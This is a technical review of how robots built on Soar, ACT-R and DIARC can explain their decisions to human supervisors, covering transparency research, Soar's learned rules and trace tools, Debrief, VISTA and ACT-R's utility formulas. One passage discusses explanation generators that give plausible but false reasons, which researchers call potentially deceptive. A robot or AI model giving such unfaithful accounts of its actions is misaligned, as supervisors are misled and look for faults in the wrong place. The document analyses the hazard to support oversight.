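# Explaining robot decisions in cognitive architectures: Soar, ACT-R and DIARC, and the costs for human oversight

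## Cognitive architectures and what a robot's supervisor needs to know

A cognitive architecture is the part of an intelligent agent that stays the same from task to task: its memory systems, its basic processes and the connections between them. The agent's knowledge of a particular task, such as clearing a table or searching a building, runs on this fixed structure roughly as a program runs on a computer. The field grew out of a 1950s ambition to write programs that could reason across many domains instead of one. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimated that there were around 300 architectures and reviewed 84 of them, 49 of which were still under active development.

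Researchers have used Soar, ACT-R and DIARC to control robots. All three architectures reason with explicit symbols, in the form of statements such as belongsTo(mug, ravenna) and rules or procedures that refer to them. Because people can read both, a robot's supervisor may be able to trace a decision back to the facts and rules behind it. However, according to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, symbolic systems excel at planning and reasoning but handle perception and changing surroundings less well, and most architectures begun since 2000 combine symbols with processing in the style of neural networks.

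### The parts and the cycle that joins them

Soar and ACT-R share most of their layout. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Laird (2022) describes it using the Common Model of Cognition, an abstract theory of the mind that he, Lebiere and Rosenbloom published in 2017. The model's five parts are perception, working memory, procedural memory, declarative memory and a motor module.

Perception turns sensor data into statements and puts them into working memory, the agent's current store of facts, goals and perceptions. Each statement is a triple of a thing, a labelled relation and a value, such as (mug, on, table). Procedural memory holds the agent's knowledge of how to act, usually as production rules, if-then rules that fire when their conditions match working memory. For example, if the goal is to clear the table, an object is on the table and the hand is empty, a rule might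 make the robot pick up the object. Declarative memory keeps long-term facts and past experiences. To retrieve one, a rule places a cue (a partial description, such as "the owner of this mug") in a buffer, a reserved area of working memory through which a module exchanges data with the rest of the system. If the retrieval succeeds, belongsTo(mug, ravenna) appears in working memory, where another rule may use it as a reason to leave Ravenna's mug alone. The motor module converts commands into movement.

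These parts interact in a short cycle. The architecture compares the contents of working memory with procedural memory, selects a single internal action and carries it out. The action changes working memory, which can trigger the next internal action, a retrieval from declarative memory, a movement or an adjustment of perception. In models of human behaviour, each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. The Common Model has no separate module for planning, language or thinking about one's own thinking; Laird holds that all complex cognition arises from sequences of these cycles. A decision large enough to interest a supervisor, such as leaving one mug on the table, may therefore take many cycles and involve many rules.

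The architecture also keeps metadata, which are numbers and links that describe its statements and rules. A common example is activation, which encodes how recently and how often the agent has used a memory, and so estimates how likely the memory is to be useful again. Metadata influence which memory the agent retrieves and which action it selects, but rules cannot test or change them directly. Laird describes a "wall" between metadata and the statements and rules they describe. An agent can notice that it retrieved a memory slowly, but it cannot access the number that made the retrieval slow. A robot that drew its explanations only from working memory would leave such numbers out.

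With few exceptions, the architecture also processes statements by their form, not their content, so it would match a meaningless string against a rule just as well as "mug". A symbol's meaning comes from how perception produced it and what the agent then does with it. A readable rule can therefore operate on a false statement.

Bello and Bringsjord argue in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind* that the Common Model has a glaring omission, and they question the standard of evidence behind the claim that the field has converged on it. Their criticism applies to the model as a theory of minds in general. The model still works as a description of Soar and ACT-R, since both programs have these parts.

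Developers build a robot's control program, or agent, on a cognitive architecture, and the agent may have abilities that the architecture lacks. Kotseruba and Tsotsos give the example of Rosie, an agent written in Soar. Rosie has a perceptual system for physical sensors, which Soar itself does not include. Whether a robot can explain its decisions likewise depends on both the architecture and what its developers built on it.

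### Three architectures and their purposes

Soar is designed mainly for building general AI agents with complex cognitive abilities. At each decision, the agent selects an operator, which is a possible action together with the rules that propose, evaluate and apply it. When the agent doesn't know enough to decide what to do next, Soar creates a substate, a workspace in which the agent can reason about why it is stuck. Soar's working memory has no size limit, which Laird thinks makes complex agents easier to build and makes Soar less likely to reproduce the limits of human short-term memory.

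ACT-R exists mainly to model how people think. A program does well when it makes the same mistakes people make in the same situation, so a program that never errs has failed. ACT-R therefore has tight limits. Its rules can access only a fixed set of buffers, each holding one memory item, and only one rule fires at a time. A program has to store intermediate results in declarative memory and then retrieve them. Developers who apply ACT-R to real-world tasks often add their own buffers to get around these limits. The purposes of Soar and ACT-R overlap somewhat, since people have also used Soar to model human behaviour and ACT-R to run practical agents.

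The Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University developed DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect Reflection and Cognition) for robots that work among people and take instructions in ordinary language. In *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*, Scheutz, Williams and colleagues call it an architecture scheme, a template that developers fill with the components a given robot needs, such as vision, speech, reasoning or arm control. The components run in parallel, each at its own rate, with no system-wide cycle and no central working memory through which everything must pass. Each may store knowledge in whatever form suits it, but the messages between them are logical expressions. The Common Model thus fits DIARC only in part. Most procedural knowledge is in action scripts, which explicitly list an action's conditions, steps and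 expected effects. A person can teach the robot a new word, object, action or rule by telling it while it works.

### The supervisor's three tasks

A supervisor is the person who monitors a robot and can instruct, correct or stop it. The supervisor's job is to approve an action before the robot starts, stop it if necessary while it runs, and find the cause afterwards if something went wrong. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, likewise describes information that people need before, during or after an interaction with a robot.

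*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, uses terms from signal detection to classify how a supervisor responds to a robot's proposals. Accepting a correct proposal is a hit, and overriding one is a miss. Accepting a wrong proposal is a false alarm, and overriding and correcting one is a correct rejection. Replacing a wrong plan with another wrong plan is classed only as an error. Good information should therefore make supervisors more likely to accept a proposal when the robot is right and less likely when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues state that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because someone who learns that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less.

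To stop a robot in time, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong. Lyons describes a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for several minutes. The hovering makes sense if the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but it indicates a problem if the robot is supposed to be flying back to base. The supervisor can tell these cases apart only by knowing the robot's current goal.

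A supervisor who looks for the cause after a failure has more time but needs more detail, because the answer determines what someone will repair. Knowing the cause also affects how people treat the robot from then on. Lyons reports an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people used an imperfect automated tool to spot targets in woodland scenes. Their trust fell after the tool made errors, but recovered faster if they had learned why it failed.

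DIARC runs its own checks at the same three moments. Before an action starts, the software verifies that no rule forbids it and that its preconditions hold. While the action runs, monitors watch the conditions that must stay true throughout, and the software cancels the action if one fails. At the end, it checks whether the expected effects occurred. Scheutz and colleagues have the software report which conditions failed in each case. Such a report can help a supervisor, though it covers only the conditions that somebody wrote down.

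### Transparency, faithfulness, legibility and predictability

Researchers use several words for a robot that people can understand, and they do not use them consistently. Lyons equates transparency with "accurate perceptions of the robot's ability, intent, and situational constraints". On this definition transparency is a matter of what the person correctly believes. He wrote partly against a narrower usage, in which transparency meant only that the robot explained its behaviour, and he listed four bodies of information that a robot's users need:

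- the intentional model: what the robot is for and how it will broadly behave, including whether it might ever override a human order
- the task model: its current goals, its progress, its abilities in the present setting and its errors
- the analytical model: the principles by which it reaches decisions
- the environment model: what it registers about terrain, weather, threats and time pressure.

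Chen and colleagues instead define transparency as how well the interface lets an operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. *Why is my robot behaving like that* defines it as a mechanism that exposes the robot's decision making. Both definitions are convenient because an engineer can verify an interface or a mechanism without asking anyone what they understood. Lyons's definition is better for supervision, though, because a robot could expose every step of its decision making while its supervisor still believed something false about it.

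A faithful explanation names what actually produced the decision. Its opposite is a plausible story told afterwards. Faithfulness depends only on how the explanation relates to the machinery, so an explanation can be faithful even if nobody understands it. A rough test is to remove the stated cause and see whether the decision changes. If the robot left the mug because it belongs to Ravenna, deleting that fact from the robot's memory should lead it to pick the mug up, unless a second reason would have been enough on its own.

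Legibility and predictability are properties of a robot's behaviour, usually its movement, and need no words. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated the two, and *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives the full definitions. Motion is legible if an observer can infer the robot's goal from it quickly, confidently and correctly. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

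A robot's most predictable movement may not be the one that shows its goal soonest. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a green object that stands close to a red one. Reaching straight for it is predictable, but for the first half of the movement the arm could be going for either object. Swinging out wide, away from the red object, makes the goal clear early, but people don't expect that path. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same definitions of these two properties and adds that even a robot with an obvious goal can move unpredictably, for instance when it replans abruptly or jitters.

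Papers use legibility and related terms differently, so readers have to check how each one defines them. *Explicability?* (2018), a taxonomy of such terms, lists "legibility or transparency" as a single concept. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) groups explicability with legibility and predictability, and traces all three to the gap between the robot's actual model or plan and what the person knows about it. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) makes the distinction that matters most for supervision, which is that explanations give reasons why a robot behaved in a certain way, whereas legibility concerns what it is doing or intends to do.

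### Three levels of information

In the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model, Chen and colleagues turned these ideas into a specification for a display. They started from an established theory of situation awareness, in which a person first perceives the elements of a situation, then comprehends what they mean together, and then projects what will happen next. They then asked what an agent has to show to support each step. Researchers later used the model to build a display for the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for a group of soldiers.

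| Level | What the operator learns | Examples from the robotic mule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Its location, remaining resources and current goal |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | The strongest motive behind the plan, such as saving time |
| 3 | Its projection of the future, with the chance of success and the uncertainty | Expected use of resources and time of arrival |

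In the underlying theory, each level of awareness builds on the one before, but the levels of the transparency model are independent, and an operator may not need all of them. Chen and colleagues note that an operator under time pressure may decide well enough with the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning in between (level 2). That combination suits quick approval but would work poorly for finding a cause afterwards, because level 2 contains most of what an investigator wants.

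*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several experiments with such displays. In the mule study, people who saw all three levels understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state better than people who saw only the first two, and they reported no extra workload. The effects were modest (eta squared between about 0.06 and 0.10), so most of the variation in people's answers had other causes. Adding markings for the robot's uncertainty brought no further gain. In another study, by Mercado and colleagues, students reviewed a software agent's plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. They were best at accepting its right recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones when they saw all three levels. In a replication by Stowers and colleagues, people again performed best with the fullest display, but this time they took longer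 to respond. A delay of a few seconds matters a good deal to someone who has to stop a robot arm, though it may not to someone approving a route.

### Where the definitions come apart

In ACT-R, where one rule fires per 50-millisecond cycle, a robot that logs every rule firing would produce ten thousand entries in a little over eight minutes. The log would accurately record which rules fired, but it would be nearly useless to a supervisor during the run because nobody could read it before approving the next action. In *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022) argue that full transparency does not require full disclosure and that too much disclosure harms it. They appeal to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that a speaker should say as much as the listener needs and no more. A listener who hears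 about all of the robot's inner workings may misjudge which of them matter at the moment.

An experiment by Wright and colleagues, also in the 2018 review, shows that a true and relevant detail can cancel the benefit of an explanation. Participants guided a convoy with the help of RoboLeader, a software agent that recommended changes of route. One group received only the recommendation, a second also received the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third received the reason and how old the information was, such as one hour. The second group chose routes better than the first and accepted fewer recommendations without thinking. The third group did about as badly as the first and reported more trust than the second. The reviewers suspect that the age of the information was ambiguous, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of quantity alone. In a second experiment, where participants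 knew more about both routes, the reasons helped nobody much and hurt those who were prone to complacency.

The log is still useful because an investigator with a search tool and an afternoon can find the rule that sent the robot the wrong way, even if a summary left that rule out. The supervisor can use the full log for the third task, but for the other two, someone has to select the relevant parts.

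A fluent explanation fails in the opposite way when the reason it gives did not cause the act. Suppose the robot leaves a mug on the table because its camera never detected it. A separate program, which composes explanations from what usually counts as a good reason, then tells the supervisor that the mug belongs to Ravenna. The explanation is short, relevant and easy to follow, and the mug may even be Ravenna's. But the supervisor believes that the robot saw the mug and respected a rule. If she tells the robot that Ravenna does not mind, the mug will stay where it is, and she will look for the fault in the wrong place. Scheutz and colleagues call systems that produce such rationalizations potentially "deceptive", because nothing guarantees that the stated reason caused the behaviour. They conclude that a system without access to its own functioning will inevitably fail to be transparent,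 and they count current deep neural networks among such systems.

Taken literally, that conclusion is too strong. An invented reason can still give people fairly accurate expectations of what a robot can do and is trying to do, if it happens to match the robot's behaviour well, and that has some value under Lyons's definition. But the supervisor cannot tell when the reason no longer matches the behaviour. Symbolic robots carry the same risk, because a programmer can attach a canned sentence to a production rule as easily as to a neural network. Their explanations are faithful only if developers generate them from the record of the decision.

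In the last case, the robot's goal is obvious but its reasons are hidden. Its arm swings wide and early towards the green cup. This legible motion gives a supervisor who does not want the cup moved ample time to stop the robot. But she cannot tell why it chose that cup, or whether it would choose the same one tomorrow. Watching for longer may not help. *Robot transparency trust and utility* observes that as robots' reasoning grows more complex, even their designers find it hard to debug from behaviour alone.

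A robot's hidden reasons matter most when its operator has information that the robot lacks. In an abstract example from the 2018 review, an agent shows its operator the three constraints it planned under. She has an intelligence report that implies the third no longer applies, so she tells the agent to drop it. If the agent had shown only its goal and its plan, both would have looked sensible, and she would have approved a worse plan than the one available. Lyons describes a similar case, in which a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this, and who also knows that someone has tampered with the sensors, can take over the navigation by hand. She could not have learned that she needed to from the robot's movements alone, however legible they were.

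## How Soar records the rules behind a decision

Soar splits the reason for an action among separate rules that propose, evaluate and apply an operator, whereas in many rule-based programs a single rule fires in each cycle and contains the whole reason. Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that all the rules that match the situation fire in parallel. To explain one action of a Soar robot, a person therefore has to find out which rules suggested it, which ranked it above the alternatives and which sent the command.

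### From proposal to action

Each decision cycle has five phases: input, proposal, decision, application and output. In one of Laird's examples, a robot has to pick up an object. During input, data about the object arrive in working memory. In the proposal phase, if the object is within 8 inches, one rule adds the fact that it is close enough to pick up. Another rule proposes moving forward if the robot can see the object, is lined up with it, has nothing in the way and is not yet close enough. Evaluation rules then rank the proposed operators. When no more rules match, a fixed procedure selects one operator. An application rule then writes a forward command into the motor buffer, and the output phase sends it to the motors. If an obstacle appears in the robot's path, the proposal rule no longer matches and Soar withdraws the proposal.

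Evaluation rules create preferences, which are statements about an operator's merit in the current situation. A rule can require, prohibit or reject an operator, mark it as best or worst, rank it against one other operator, or mark it as indifferent, meaning as good a choice as the others. According to the Soar manual, the decision procedure applies these preferences in a fixed order. A single required operator is selected immediately, unless another rule prohibits it. Otherwise the procedure removes the prohibited and rejected operators, then any operator ranked below another candidate, and then looks for one marked best. Anyone reading a trace needs to know this order, because if one rule marks A as best and another ranks B above A, Soar selects B.

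Soar chooses at random when the program marks the options as indifferent. The manual's running example has three blocks on a table and six possible first moves, all marked indifferent. If someone asks why block A moved first, the faithful answer is that no rule favoured that move. Developers can also attach numbers to operators to bias the random choice, and reinforcement learning can adjust those numbers after rewards. Laird points out that the learned numbers count only when the other preferences leave the choice open. A developer can therefore write a rule against collisions that holds from the start, whatever the robot learns later.

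A developer can inspect an ordinary choice with Soar's *preferences* command, which prints the current preferences, the names of the rules that created them and, optionally, the facts that those rules matched. This is a good decision trace, but it is temporary because Soar deletes a preference as soon as the rule behind it stops matching. The agent itself cannot consult the ranking, because preferences are stored in a separate memory. The only preference information its rules can test is whether an operator is a candidate. They cannot test the architecture's metadata either.

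### When the rules do not settle the choice

If the preferences fail to produce a decision, Soar reaches an impasse and creates a substate in which to resolve it. The type of impasse indicates what was missing:

- In a tie, rules have proposed two or more operators and nothing decides between them.
- In a conflict, the preferences contradict each other, for example by ranking A above B and B above A.
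- In a constraint failure, rules require two operators at once, or both require and prohibit the same one.
- In a no-change impasse, either no rule has proposed anything usable, or Soar has selected an operator and no rule can complete it right away.

Each new substate starts with a full description of its cause, such as the list of tied operators. This description could help a supervisor see what knowledge the robot lacked, as well as that it was stuck. But a display that reported every impasse as a lack of knowledge would raise many false alarms, because Soar also reaches a no-change impasse when a robot is waiting for a movement to finish, or when it breaks a large operator such as "fetch" into smaller ones such as "find the object" and "go to the object".

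Inside the substate, the agent uses the same cycle of proposing, selecting and applying operators. Suppose a robot has to reach a distant room and has no rule for choosing between two adjacent rooms. It can imagine moving into each, compare how close it would then be to its destination, and create a preference for the better one. That preference is the substate's result, which stays in memory and resolves the tie. Soar deletes everything else in the substate, including the imagined moves and the comparison, before the robot moves.

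### How Soar turns the reasoning into a rule

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of control mechanisms, distinguishes Soar from ACT-R by the link between operators, impasses, substates and learning. Through its learning mechanism, chunking, Soar can build a new rule whenever a substate produces a result. In similar situations, the rule produces the same result directly, so the agent no longer needs a substate to reach it.

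To build the rule, Soar works backwards from the result. It checks each fact matched by the rule firing that created the result. A fact that already existed outside the substate becomes a condition of the new rule. If a fact arose inside the substate, Soar goes back to the firing that created it and repeats the check, until every path reaches facts from outside. Soar then replaces particular objects with variables where the original rules allow it, and adds restrictions from those rules, such as "less than 7". Because the conditions come from the dependencies between actual firings, this procedure is close to an automatic search for the reasons behind a result.

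The documentation for Soar's *explain* command, which lets developers browse such a search, uses the example of an agent that moves blocks with a gripper. The agent selected an operator to pick up a block, but no rule could carry it out in one step. Soar therefore created a substate, in which five rule firings led to a command to move the gripper above the block.

| Firing | What the rule did | What it used from outside the substate |
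|---|---|---|
| 27 | Linked the substate to the top state, which holds the facts about the blocks and gripper | The location of the top state |
| 28 | Named the substate after the operator it had to carry out | The operator's name, "pick-up" |
| 29 | Noted which block to move | The block attached to the operator |
| 30 | Proposed moving the gripper above that block | The block is clear; the gripper is up, empty and above something else |
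| 31 | Wrote the movement command | The place in working memory for gripper commands |

Soar started from firing 31. Three of its seven conditions matched facts outside the substate, and the other four led back to firings 27 and 30. Five of firing 30's nine conditions matched outside facts, and the other four led back to firings 27, 28 and 29. The finished rule has 14 conditions and 2 actions, which name the command and its destination. In plain English, if the agent is picking up a clear block and its gripper is raised, empty and above something else, the rule moves the gripper above the block.

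A developer can step through the five firings one at a time, or switch from the variables to the values that matched on that occasion, such as block B3. That would explain why the gripper moved sideways before it went down, but not why the agent chose block B3, because the rule takes the pick-up operator as given. Explaining that choice would require the preferences that existed when the agent selected the operator.

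### A thousand simple rules or eight general ones

Soar's current learning algorithm generalises much further than the one in version 9.4. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, reports that an agent for written arithmetic learned 1,263 rules under version 9.4 but only 8 under version 9.6.

They print one rule from each set. The older rule covers a column with 0 above 7, where the top digits of the next two columns are 0 and 5. Once the agent has borrowed from the 5, the rule writes 3 as the answer for the column. The newer rule covers any column whose top digit is smaller than its bottom digit, if the next column has 0 on top and the one after that has a digit to borrow from.

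A single older rule is easy to check, since the reader mainly has to confirm that 10 minus 7 is 3. But reviewing the whole set at one minute per rule would take about 21 hours, and the reviewer would still know nothing about combinations of digits that the agent had not yet met. A person who has to approve what an agent has learned is better off with the smaller set of eight rules, which can be reviewed in one sitting. These rules are still hard to read, however. The printed example has more than thirty conditions, with restrictions linking one variable to another, and a mistake in it would affect every calculation it matches. A careful reviewer would also try the eight rules on worked examples.

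### What a learned rule leaves out

The developers call a learned rule correct if it produces exactly what the original reasoning would have produced. If Soar blocked the rule, the agent should repeat its reasoning in the substate and reach the same result. A correct rule therefore gives a supervisor a fair summary of the conditions under which the agent acts, but it can omit several things.

Learned rules are designed to skip the intermediate steps. According to the Soar developers, one firing of a learned rule can replace hundreds of firings in some real-world agents. The next time the gripper agent picks up a block in the same circumstances, the five firings in the table do not take place, so even a complete log of the new run would not contain them. The 14 conditions accurately record what triggered the movement, but the steps that connect them to the movement happened on an earlier occasion,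 and nobody can look them up unless Soar recorded them then.

By default, Soar does not record the rules behind a decision. Learning is off until a developer enables it, and so is the setting that records how each rule came about. Soar's developers often record everything while debugging because it adds little overhead, which suggests that a robot's builders could do so too. They would have to turn the setting on before the robot learned the rule.

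Soar may also leave out the preferences that shaped the choice, because by default it does not trace back through the rules that ranked the operators inside a substate. The reasoning is that preferences should only help an agent find a solution faster, while the conditions for a correct solution belong in the rules that propose operators. The developers acknowledge that agents do not always follow this pattern.

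Suppose a robot is clearing a table and works out in a substate which mug to take. A proposal rule suggests every mug on the table, and an evaluation rule rejects any mug that belongs to Ravenna. The robot takes another mug, and Soar learns a rule. With the default setting, the learned rule has the robot pick up a mug whenever it is clearing the table and its hand is empty, with no condition about who owns the mug. The next time, the rule may match Ravenna's mug and send the command before the agent reaches the substate in which it would have rejected that mug. A supervisor who read the trace would find a simple and faithful explanation of the wrong action. A setting called add-osk makes Soar include the relevant preferences when it learns a rule, though this slows it somewhat. The manual recommends considering the setting for agents built like this one.

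Soar's record has other gaps that no setting fully closes. If a rule in the substate fired because a temporary fact was absent, Soar cannot determine what would have made the fact present, so it leaves out that part of the reasoning. It also has no access to the reasons long-term memory returned one item instead of another. If the agent chose an operator at random or by numeric preference, Soar learns no rule, because the same reasoning might lead to a different result next time.

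For agents that people teach by instruction, the developers describe how to deliberately keep the instruction out of the learned rule. The agent stores the instruction in long-term memory and recalls it inside the substate, so that the new rule will not depend on hearing the instruction again. This makes sense because the robot would otherwise need the same instruction every time. But if someone later asks why the robot stacks the plates on the left, the true answer may be that they told it to, and the rule will not contain that information.

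*CogRec* (2025) presents a recommender system that combines Soar with a large language model. When the agent reaches an impasse, it queries the language model for advice, and chunking turns the response into a permanent rule. A person can read the rule but can trace it back only to the model's response, because no rule firings produced that response.

The explain command is a tool for programmers. Users type short commands and get back variables, numbered firings and tables of identifiers. The function for showing where a rule's restrictions came from does not work yet. The developers added the command because the analysis behind the newer, more general rules had made it "far more difficult to understand how the learned rules were formed". Like a full log of rule firings, the command is better suited to investigation after a run than to supervision during one.

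### Storing more of the trace

The simplest remedy is to record the reasoning while it happens. This works even when learning is off, because Soar still analyses each result of a substate to determine how long the result should stay in memory. It builds a temporary rule, called a justification, which links the result to the exact facts behind it. Soar discards the justification once those facts change, but its explain command can keep a record if a developer requests this in advance.

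Soar's episodic memory is a second source, since it stores a snapshot at the end of every decision. An agent can step backwards through the snapshots to find out what led to the present situation, and Laird lists reconstructing and debugging a course of action among the memory's uses. However, the snapshots cover only the top state, so they show the situation in which the robot acted but not its reasoning in a substate. Developers also tend to exclude fast-changing sensor data to save space, though an investigator may need those data after an accident.

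*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a similar remedy for agents built from language models. The method first turns the stored record of an agent's steps into a structured report, then uses that report to write a short account for the user. The reports were substantially more faithful to the record than those a language model wrote when simply prompted for them. The comparison measured faithfulness to the recorded steps, which may not include everything that happened inside the model.

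### Debrief: replaying the decision

Someone or something must still select the parts of a stored trace that matter. Johnson (1994) argued in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* that explanations which list or paraphrase rule firings tend to fail because they contain too much programming detail and too little about the domain. His system, Debrief, explained the decisions of TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot written in Soar. More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical mission, but Debrief kept only several hundred records, which stored changes in the pilot's working memory at each decision that a developer had marked as worth explaining.

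After a mission, the user could select a statement such as "I started using my weapons" and ask for the reason. Debrief then reconstructed the contents of working memory at that moment and ran the pilot's rules on them, disconnected from the simulator, to confirm that they led to the same decision. Next it removed facts one at a time, rerunning the rules each time. If the decision changed, Debrief included the missing fact in the explanation. For the weapons decision this took seven reruns, two to establish that the enemy aircraft was relevant and five to identify which of its properties were. The pilot had fired partly because it had classified the aircraft as hostile and had satisfied the rules of engagement. Debrief also reported that the pilot would have flown closer in slightly different circumstances.

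Here the agent applies the removal test for a faithful explanation to itself. Johnson needed such a method partly because a Soar agent cannot read its own rules, though it can experiment on them from the outside. The results of each experiment also became learned rules, so Debrief could explain similar decisions later with fewer reruns.

Johnson notes that Debrief may overlook a reason that depends on something being absent, unless the developer has represented the absence explicitly with a value such as "unknown". Removing facts one at a time will also miss cases where either of two facts was enough for the decision, because removing just one leaves the decision unchanged. The replay uses the agent's current rules, so if the agent has learned new ones since the mission, it might reach the same decision through different reasoning.

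Johnson tried Debrief's explanations on US Naval Reserve fighter pilots while the system was still in development. He reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for judging whether the simulated pilot behaved properly and for building confidence in it, but he gives no figures and describes no comparison group. The pilots complained that they wanted to question statements in the explanations, for example to ask how the simulated pilot knew that the rules of engagement were satisfied. Johnson therefore added a way to ask about beliefs. Debrief answered the question about the rules of engagement by saying that the simulated pilot had identified the aircraft electronically and that a surveillance plane had confirmed the identification.

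### VISTA: explaining from outside the agent

In *Explaining Agent Behavior* (2006), Taylor, Knudsen and Holt criticised Debrief for being tied closely to one agent and for slowing that agent down. They worked at Soar Technology, which builds Soar agents, and extended the company's VISTA toolkit with a separate explanation agent. This agent receives a log of the simulated pilot's behaviour but has no direct access to the pilot's decisions. It reconstructs the reasons for them by combining the log with engineers' descriptions of air combat and of the pilot's design, such as which goals serve which larger goals and the conditions for each goal.

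The user sees a map and radar display and can click on an aircraft or a goal. For a goal, the explanation agent states the goal's purpose, the conditions that led the pilot to adopt it, the alternatives, and why the pilot is not pursuing them. This is much closer to what a supervisor needs than a list of rule firings. Taylor and colleagues accept the drawback that these explanations are a step removed from the pilot's internal workings. That drawback could be serious in an agent that learns. If a new rule changed the pilot's reasons and nobody updated the written description of the pilot's design, VISTA could keep giving the reasons the engineers had intended, producing plausible but unfaithful explanations.

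They tested the system with twelve people: six software testers and six engineers with experience programming such agents. Half of each group used the full display, and half used a reduced one without goals or explanations. Everyone studied a description of a correct interception and then watched recordings of three missions. In one the pilot did everything right, in another it chose the wrong missile, and in the third it began the interception too early.

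Most participants in both groups spotted errors that were visible in the aircraft's behaviour. Those with explanations described the pilot's goals and decisions better, gave more accurate times and distances, and were more consistent across the missions. Taylor and colleagues report these results only in words, and with three people in each combination of background and display, chance could explain much of the difference. The reduced display also lacked the enemy's range and bearing, which may account for the advantage on distances instead of the explanations. No experts in air combat took part.

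People had the most trouble seeing errors in which the pilot did the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reasons. Most people with the full display detected errors much more consistently. They watched recordings, which they could pause and rewind.

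## How numbers choose between rules in ACT-R

An ACT-R rule is as readable as a Soar rule. *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2014) gives an example from the game rock, paper, scissors, in which a rule records a win if the opponent played scissors and the agent played rock. Explaining a decision becomes harder when several rules match at once. Soar usually ranks the options with preferences, which are also readable statements. ACT-R gives each rule a number called its utility, adds random noise, and fires the matching rule with the highest total.

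### Utility and noise

Suppose a robot is clearing a table, its hand is empty and two rules match. One rule would pick up the mug and the other the plate. Each rule's utility estimates how well things have gone after the robot used it. Developers decide which outcomes earn a reward, and when a reward arrives, ACT-R updates every rule that has fired since the last one:

U(n) = U(n−1) + α[R(n) − U(n−1)]

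U(n) is the rule's utility after its nth use, and α is the learning rate. R(n) is the reward minus the seconds that passed between the rule's selection and the reward. Suppose α is 0.2, two rules each have a utility of 10, and a reward of 14 arrives. The rule selected 2 seconds earlier receives 12, so its utility rises to 10.4. The rule selected 6 seconds earlier receives 8, so its utility falls to 9.6. The credit depends on when the rule was selected, not on whether it contributed to the success.

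The noise makes the choice a matter of probability. If s is the size of the noise, rule i fires with probability

P(i) = exp(Uᵢ / (√2 s)) / Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ / (√2 s))

where the sum covers all the matching rules. Let the mug rule have a utility of 10 and the plate rule 9, with s = 0.5. The mug rule is then about four times as likely to fire, so the robot takes the mug about 80% of the time. In exactly the same situation, it takes the plate one time in five. A supervisor who watched ten such choices would have about a one in nine chance of never seeing the robot take the plate.

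If she asks why it took the plate, the rule's conditions give only part of the answer, because the mug rule's conditions held too. The complete answer is that both actions were allowed, past rewards had given the mug rule a higher utility, and the robot took the plate by chance. Even when the robot takes the mug, the mug rule's higher utility only made that choice more likely. The removal test for a faithful explanation therefore has to compare probabilities here. For example, lowering the mug rule's utility to 9 would reduce its chance of firing from 80% to 50%.

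The supervisor might also ask why the mug rule has a utility of 10. The number summarises many earlier rewards without recording what happened each time. An older version of ACT-R kept more information. According to Gall and Frühwirth, it calculated utility as PG − C, where P is the rule's past success rate, G is the value of the goal (usually 20 seconds) and C is the average time the rule took. A rule that succeeded 90% of the time and took 3 seconds would have a utility of 15, and so would a rule that succeeded 80% of the time and took 1 second. A developer could see from P and C that the first rule was more reliable and the second was faster, whereas the current formula stores only the total.

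Developers can reduce the noise, but a robot that learns needs some of it. *ACT-R/E* (Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues, 2013) describes a model of how infants learn to follow another person's gaze. At first the model usually looks at random objects, because its gaze-following rule has a much lower utility. That rule fires occasionally, but only because of noise. When it does, it earns rewards more often than random looking does, so it eventually becomes the rule the model usually selects.

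Noise also helps ACT-R imitate people, which is a doubtful advantage in a robot. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes a model of an experiment in which people guessed which of two buttons would light up. One button lit up 90% of the time, so always choosing it would have been best. With enough practice, the model, which used the older utility formula, would have settled on choosing it 86% of the time, in line with people's tendency to match their choices to the odds. A robot that chose this way would be right about 79% of the time instead of 90%.

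A safety rule should therefore not depend on utility. If the robot must never take Ravenna's mug, the developer can add a condition to the pick-up rule that the mug must belong to someone other than Ravenna. As long as ACT-R requires exact matches, the rule cannot fire for Ravenna's mug, however high the rule's utility.

### Which memory comes back

That condition only works if the robot remembers correctly whose mug it is. Here too, ACT-R chooses by number, this time by activation. It calculates the main component, base-level activation, from the times at which the agent used the memory:

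B = ln(Σ t⁻ᵈ)

Each t is the number of seconds since one past use, and d is the decay rate, commonly 0.5. If the robot used a memory 4 and 16 seconds ago, the two uses contribute 0.5 and 0.25, and B is ln 0.75, or about −0.29. Trafton and colleagues interpret activation as the log-odds that the agent will need the memory in its current context. Under that interpretation, the robot has about a 43% chance of needing this memory, ignoring any boost from the context.

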